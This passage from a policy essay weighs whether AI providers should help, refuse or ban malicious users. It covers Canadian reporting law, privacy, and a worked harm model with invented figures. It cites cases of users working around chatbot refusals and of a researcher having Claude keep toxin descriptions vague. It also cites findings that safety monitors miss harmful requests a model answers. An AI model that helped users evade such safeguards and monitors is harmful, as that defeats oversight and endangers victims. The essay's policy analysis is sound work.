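The provincial government is suing OpenAI in California and argues that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass*). That is possible, but the call would have come eight months before the attack and, as far as has been publicly reported, would have concerned violent scenarios that named neither the school nor a date. An officer might have visited and found no grounds to act. A coroner's inquest may show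 what the police could have done, since it will examine the role of AI, how Van Rootselaar got her weapons and whether public services failed.

### Whether to require a warning

The law in most English-speaking countries doesn't generally require a stranger to prevent a crime, but it makes exceptions for some special relationships. In 1976, California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a patient's intended victim. The case involved a patient who told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and then did so. An AI company can resemble a therapist when a user confides in its model, but it has never met the user, may not know their real name, and has millions of other users.

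US federal privacy law lets providers give the authorities a user's messages in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but De Mello Barreto notes that providers have no clear duty to do so. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, thinks Tumbler Ridge shows the danger of letting companies decide whether to make such reports, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

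Canada's government has so far chosen to make companies disclose their practices on contacting the police rather than require them to report threats. Its Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would make large services describe how they decide whether to contact the police about a risk of death or serious injury, and report how often they do so. A new Digital Safety Commission would publish guidelines on when to notify the RCMP, and a review after five years would consider making notification compulsory. In *Everything All At Once*, the law professor Geist (2026) supports this approach because he thinks mandatory reports of private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage corporate surveillance. The approach is fairly weak, though, since a company would have to describe its criteria only "if any" exist.

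Another part of the bill conflicts with the idea of keeping users talking. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, a large chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. The provider could leave the account open and keep its records, but it couldn't let the model continue without interruption to find out the user's target.

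Critics disagree about how such laws would affect monitoring. De Mello Barreto warns that if companies only have to report the threats they find, some may stop looking. They could move models onto users' devices or encrypt conversations so that even they can't read them. American law already requires companies to report child sexual abuse images they discover, but not to search for them. Meta reports such images from public Facebook pages, but it can't see those sent through WhatsApp's encrypted messages.

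The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms predicts the opposite in *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. It expects unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue to make companies monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police.

Both could be right about different rules. A company penalized only for failing to act on what it discovers has a reason to discover less. If it can also be penalized for failing to respond when a user threatens to kill someone, it needs a way to notice the threat. Canada's Bill C-34 includes the second kind of duty for chatbots, but it also specifies that it does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. Companies may find it hard to meet that duty without some proactive searching. An automated check inside the conversation, which keeps nothing unless it finds a threat, might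 satisfy both provisions.

### The privacy cost of watching everyone

To find the few users who are planning violence, a provider has to examine the conversations of many who aren't. O'Leary describes ChatGPT as a service for hundreds of millions of people. If a service with 500 million users wrongly reported only one in 100,000 to the police, it would report 5,000 innocent people. Some would be novelists, and others would be frightened by their own thoughts and looking for help. A police visit could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and people who heard about such visits might stop confiding in a chatbot or anyone else.

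Stricter criteria would reduce these mistakes, but OpenAI's strict old criteria are why nobody called the police about Van Rootselaar. The law scholar Emily Laidlaw told The Logic that a government that gets involved would have to define the threshold "very narrowly". British Columbia wants national thresholds for all AI companies. Common rules would at least stop a person's privacy from depending on which chatbot they used, but they wouldn't remove the trade-off between false reports and missed ones.

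Reading and reporting also harm users to different degrees. An automated scan that deletes its result intrudes less than an employee reading a conversation, and an employee who reads it and closes the file does less damage than one who sends it to the police. A provider could therefore let its classifiers flag users fairly freely, have a small trained team read what they flag, and refer very few people to the police. This wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to the scan itself, but it would limit how many innocent users the police visit.

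Courts may object if a government makes the scanning compulsory. De Mello Barreto points out that the US Supreme Court upheld a law requiring banks to record customers' transactions, partly because officials still needed legal process to see the records. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case about mobile phone location data, the Court gave more protection to records that reveal a great deal about a person's life. Conversations with a chatbot can reveal more than a bank statement or a map of someone's movements. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms also protects people against unreasonable searches by the state, and according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a law that authorises a search must intrude no more than reasonably necessary.

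De Mello Barreto suggests limiting any compulsory scheme to catastrophic misuse, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Automated systems would look only for specific signs of such misuse, companies would delete the data after a set time unless a warrant preserved it, and police could not use it to investigate lesser crimes. The scheme would make sense for users seeking the missing step towards a biological weapon, because overlooking even one could lead to disaster. It would have missed Van Rootselaar, and it would not cover the parcel fraudster, whom the provider could still investigate under its own terms of service.

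## Comparing the options with a worked example

The fourth premise is that when a provider refuses malicious users, the loss to defenders outweighs the harm prevented. Nobody has the figures to settle this, but a small model with invented numbers can show which figures matter.

### The model

Suppose a malicious user's plan would do harm H without any AI. The provider's model would add U to that harm, and the best substitute the user could find elsewhere would add W. H, U and W must share a unit, such as thousands of dollars or people defrauded.

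If the provider helps the user and watches, it has a chance S of learning enough to stop the operation. If it refuses and watches, the chance is T, which is probably lower because refused users reveal less. Stopping an operation prevents all its harm.

After a refusal, a share g of users give up, a share d leave for the substitute, and a share k stay and keep trying without success. After an immediate ban nobody stays, so k is zero. The expected harm, meaning the average over many such users, is:

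- help and watch: (1 − S)(H + U)
- refuse and watch: d(H + W) + k(1 − T)H
- ban at once: d(H + W)

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose H is 100, U is 60, W is 30, S is 0.5 and T is 0.3. After a refusal, 20% of users give up, 30% leave and 50% stay. After a ban, 30% give up and 70% leave.

- Helping gives 0.5 × 160 = 80.
- Refusing and watching gives 0.3 × 130 = 39 for the users who leave, plus 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35 for those who stay, which makes 74.
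- Banning at once gives 0.7 × 130 = 91.

Refusing and watching results in the least harm, even though helping stops more operations. If the provider helps 100 users, 50 fail, but the other 50 do 160 units of harm each. If it refuses 100 users, 20 give up and the provider stops another 15. The remaining 65 do only about 114 units each, because none of them has the provider's model.

Helping breaks even with refusing when (1 − S) × 160 = 74, which gives an S of about 0.54. The example used an invented value of 0.5, so a slightly more optimistic guess about the investigators would have ranked helping first.

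### Changing the uplift

The order changes if the substitute catches up with the provider's model, or if the provider's model pulls far ahead.

| Invented case | Help and watch | Refuse and watch | Ban at once | S at which helping matches refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker substitute (U = 60, W = 30) | 80 | 74 | 91 | 0.54 |
| Equal substitute (U = 60, W = 60) | 80 | 83 | 112 | 0.48 |
| Far stronger provider's model (U = 1,000, W = 30) | 550 | 74 | 91 | 0.93 |

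With an equal substitute, everyone who leaves does 30 more units of harm. This adds 9 to the total for refusing, because 30% of users leave, and 21 to the total for banning, because 70% do. The total for helping stays at 80, since the users it helps don't need the substitute. Helping therefore has the lowest total, as it would for any W above 50. This is the scenario most favorable to the visibility argument, and it is becoming more realistic as open-weight models catch up.

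But the formula for helping assumes that nobody leaves a provider that helps them, and some users prefer private models whatever the provider does. If a private model is an equal substitute, each user who leaves does 160 units of harm that the provider can't see. If 4 in 100 users left because they prefer private models, helping would no longer be the better option.

When the provider's model is far stronger, the totals for refusing and banning don't change, because neither gives malicious users that model's help. The total for helping rises to 550, and investigators would have to stop 93% of the assisted operations to make up for it. The total for refusing depends on the refusals working. If 5% of the users who stayed got past them, it would rise from 74 to 86.

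Immediate bans do worse than refusing and watching in every row, but the model slightly understates their value because it leaves out the records the provider already holds, which it could use to warn targets after a user has left. In the weaker-substitute case, if those records gave a one in three chance of stopping a user who had left, banning and refusing would tie at about 61. A provider that searches its logs and warns victims as it closes accounts, as Anthropic did with the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, may therefore lose little by banning quickly.

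### Which numbers have evidence behind them

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence about U, at least for hacking, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state agency. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success, and compared the result with and without AI. Nine security experts supplied estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other attacks, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts.

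With the AI of 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing, and fell for elite espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues suspect that part of the fall is an artefact of the simulated experts giving too little weight to rare, very costly attacks.

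For small-company ransomware, which both groups estimated, the human experts' figure for the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. An error of that size in U would decide the comparison. In the weaker-substitute case, dividing U by ten would lower the total for helping to 53, well below refusing, and multiplying U by ten would raise the total to 350. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also had little data on H, since attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet.

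The evidence on W is mostly indirect. Tests by Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute compare open-weight models with hosted ones on hacking tasks, which gives a rough idea of W relative to U. The tests don't measure harm, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that the real-world use and effects of open-weight models are hard to track.

Many studies don't compare a model with any alternative. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) gives the example of a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. Policymakers took notice, but the exercise didn't test whether the students would have done as well with Google. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations of open-weight models still lack this kind of systematic comparison.

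We have individual cases for g, d and k, such as those in the Cisco Talos collection, but no figures for the shares. A provider could estimate how many users give up by adapting a method from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). In that method, a developer pays testers to get harmful requests past its safeguards and records how long the testers take. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The developer then adds these delays to the time an attack would take with an unrestricted model, and compares the total with experts' estimates of how long attackers would be willing to spend.

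The uplift model from Clymer and colleagues is the published model most similar to the worked example. It defines uplift as the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk if nobody had released it. It has no term for users who switch to another model, or for what a provider learns by watching those who stay. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Testers could report when they would have left the hosted model and downloaded another. Their reports would provide a first estimate of d, though people paid to persist may behave differently from criminals.

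There is no published evidence on S or T. No provider that watched operations has reported what share of them it stopped. An experiment would have to help some attackers and refuse others at random. Goldstein and Sastry explain that researchers can't run this kind of experiment because, to learn how a Russian propaganda agency would use a new system, they would have to give the agency the system.

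An estimate of S based only on operations that investigators have already found can easily be too high. If a provider stopped refusing malicious users in general, S would be the chance of noticing an operation multiplied by the chance of then stopping it. A provider that noticed half of all operations would have an S of at most 0.5, which is below the 0.54 it needs in the weaker-substitute case.

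Harmful requests may also be harder to detect when the model answers them. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested monitors that look for signs of harm in a model's internal activity. At a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless requests, the monitors missed half of one group of harmful requests that the model had answered and 14% of those it had refused.

### What the model leaves out

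What a provider learns from watching one user can protect people whom that user would never have attacked. The students in Changsha produced working exploits for several families of network and security equipment, according to Anthropic. If a provider reported the flaws behind such exploits to the manufacturers, every customer could benefit, but the lessons are worth nothing if the provider keeps them to itself. In the weaker-substitute case, helping is only 6 units behind, so it would come first if its lessons were worth more than 6 units more than the lessons from refusing.

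A service that helps malicious users would also attract more of them. Forum users already compare models by how little they refuse, and Zhipu's staff moved to models whose safeguards they thought weaker. Some criminals work hard to get access to a good model. The Russian-speaking criminal who had attacked hotel booking sites targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. He said he wanted to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, but he failed.

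Whether newcomers increase harm depends on what they would have done otherwise. In the weaker-substitute case, a hacker who comes back from a private model does 80 units of expected harm instead of 130, a reduction of 50. Someone who would not have committed a crime without easy help adds 80. Newcomers therefore increase harm overall if more than about 38% of them would otherwise have committed no crime.

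The real mix is unknown, but there are reasons to expect many novices. Hackers who moved to private models for secrecy have no reason to return, while novices gain the most from a model that writes everything for them. More users would also give the same investigators more work, which would lower S for everyone. A provider could try to help only a few accounts it was already watching. Few outsiders would hear of this at first, but word could spread because criminals share tips about which accounts and wordings get results.

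The model also treats every user as malicious. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can reliably infer a user's intentions from a request. They gave three leading language models the same task with two different introductions, and all three refused one version and carried out the other.

They suggest judging the technical content instead. A provider would consider how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer would supply, how much it could help defenders, and how often honest users need it. The provider might then answer a common request to check code for flaws, but refuse one to find flaws, write exploits and run them against strangers. Including the harm of refusing honest users would make refusal look worse in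 the worked example, especially for routine security work. But providers should also avoid watching too many accounts, since most of the people watched might be innocent.

The calculation can also give extra weight to harm that the provider helps cause. In the equal-substitute case, helping leads to less harm than refusing (80 versus 83). The two options tie if harm added by the provider's own model counts for 10% more than other harm, and refusing is better if it counts for more than that. Someone who thinks a provider must never knowingly help an attacker would reject the calculation altogether.

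### Bulk fraud

Fraudsters who work in bulk can get much the same help elsewhere, so their case is closest to the equal-substitute row, where helping is slightly better than refusing.

The model handles fraud badly in another way, though, because it treats an operation as a single event that the provider either stops or doesn't. Fraudsters take money every day while investigators watch. In the dating-app scheme, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas, which talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks, or around 1,800 a day. The model would count the scheme as stopped even if many of those people had already paid.

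The most useful evidence in that case didn't depend on letting the scheme continue. The operators' documentation described software that activated only while Apple or Google was reviewing the apps, and a payment page that the operators could hide during review. Anthropic passed the details to both companies, which could then look for the same tricks in other apps. It also told the AI companies whose models the scheme used for pictures and for suggesting replies for its paid workers to send.

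Fraud also seems the crime most likely to attract newcomers, because it needs little skill once a model does the writing. For these reasons, a provider would probably do better to refuse, review its records quickly, close the accounts and tell the companies that carry the fraudsters' apps, messages and payments. The table's narrow advantage for helping is too fragile to outweigh these reasons.

### State espionage

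State hackers are paid and ordered to do this work, so few will give up because a chatbot refused. If none gave up, and half left after a refusal while the other half stayed, the total for refusing in the weaker-substitute case would rise from 74 to 100. The total for helping would still be 80, and helping would be the better option as long as S was above about 0.38. What a provider learns about a spy agency can also protect many other targets. The visibility argument is more persuasive here than for the other two types of harm.

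There are still good reasons to doubt that investigators could stop enough of these operations. A spy agency can split its work between several models, and stolen information can't be taken back. According to Anthropic, Midnight Blizzard took mail records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Stopping the group afterwards would have prevented only further thefts.

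The value of U is also uncertain. The simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' study estimated that the AI of 2025 would hinder an elite spy agency more than help it. That estimate is probably out of date, because in 2026 Midnight Blizzard was using AI to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it.

A provider could instead limit itself to minor help, such as editing reports. If that added only 10 units of harm and kept every user, S would need to be only 0.33 to match the original 74 for refusing. That is much easier to reach than 0.54 and barely above the 0.3 that watching achieves without any help. However, some spies would surely leave if they got only minor help. If the provider also warned the targeted ministry, the ministry could protect its real secrets while investigators kept watching.

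### Biological weapons

A user could do far more harm with help on a biological weapon than without it, so the table's last row fits this case best. A provider would have to stop nearly every project it helped, and no provider has shown that it can.

Even an equally good open-weight model might not change this. If W also rose to 1,000 but only 30% of refused users left, refusing would score 365 and helping 550, because the provider would still be withholding uplift from everyone who gave up or stayed. Helping would score better only if about 48% or more left, which is more likely when the substitute is just as good. An average is also a poor guide when one success could start a pandemic, because people can't recover from a pandemic the way a company recovers from a series of small frauds.

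A developer can refuse to help with research and still learn about it. The blocked chikungunya application led Anthropic to the platform behind it. But Anthropic also learned some things because Claude helped. In another case, a researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme had Claude co-write progress reports and told it to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague. Anthropic thinks such disclosures are valuable to defenders. It does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and similar work on toxins can lead to painkillers.

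It concludes that a company can safely offer the most capable biology models only to vetted users. Andrew Weber, who ran the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, agrees. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he adds that researchers from Russia, China and North Korea should have no access at all, because those countries are still developing banned weapons. Defenders would learn less about such researchers under his policy. That seems acceptable while the best hosted models are well ahead in biology, and a provider can recover some of the lost information by keeping the refused requests and having someone read them.
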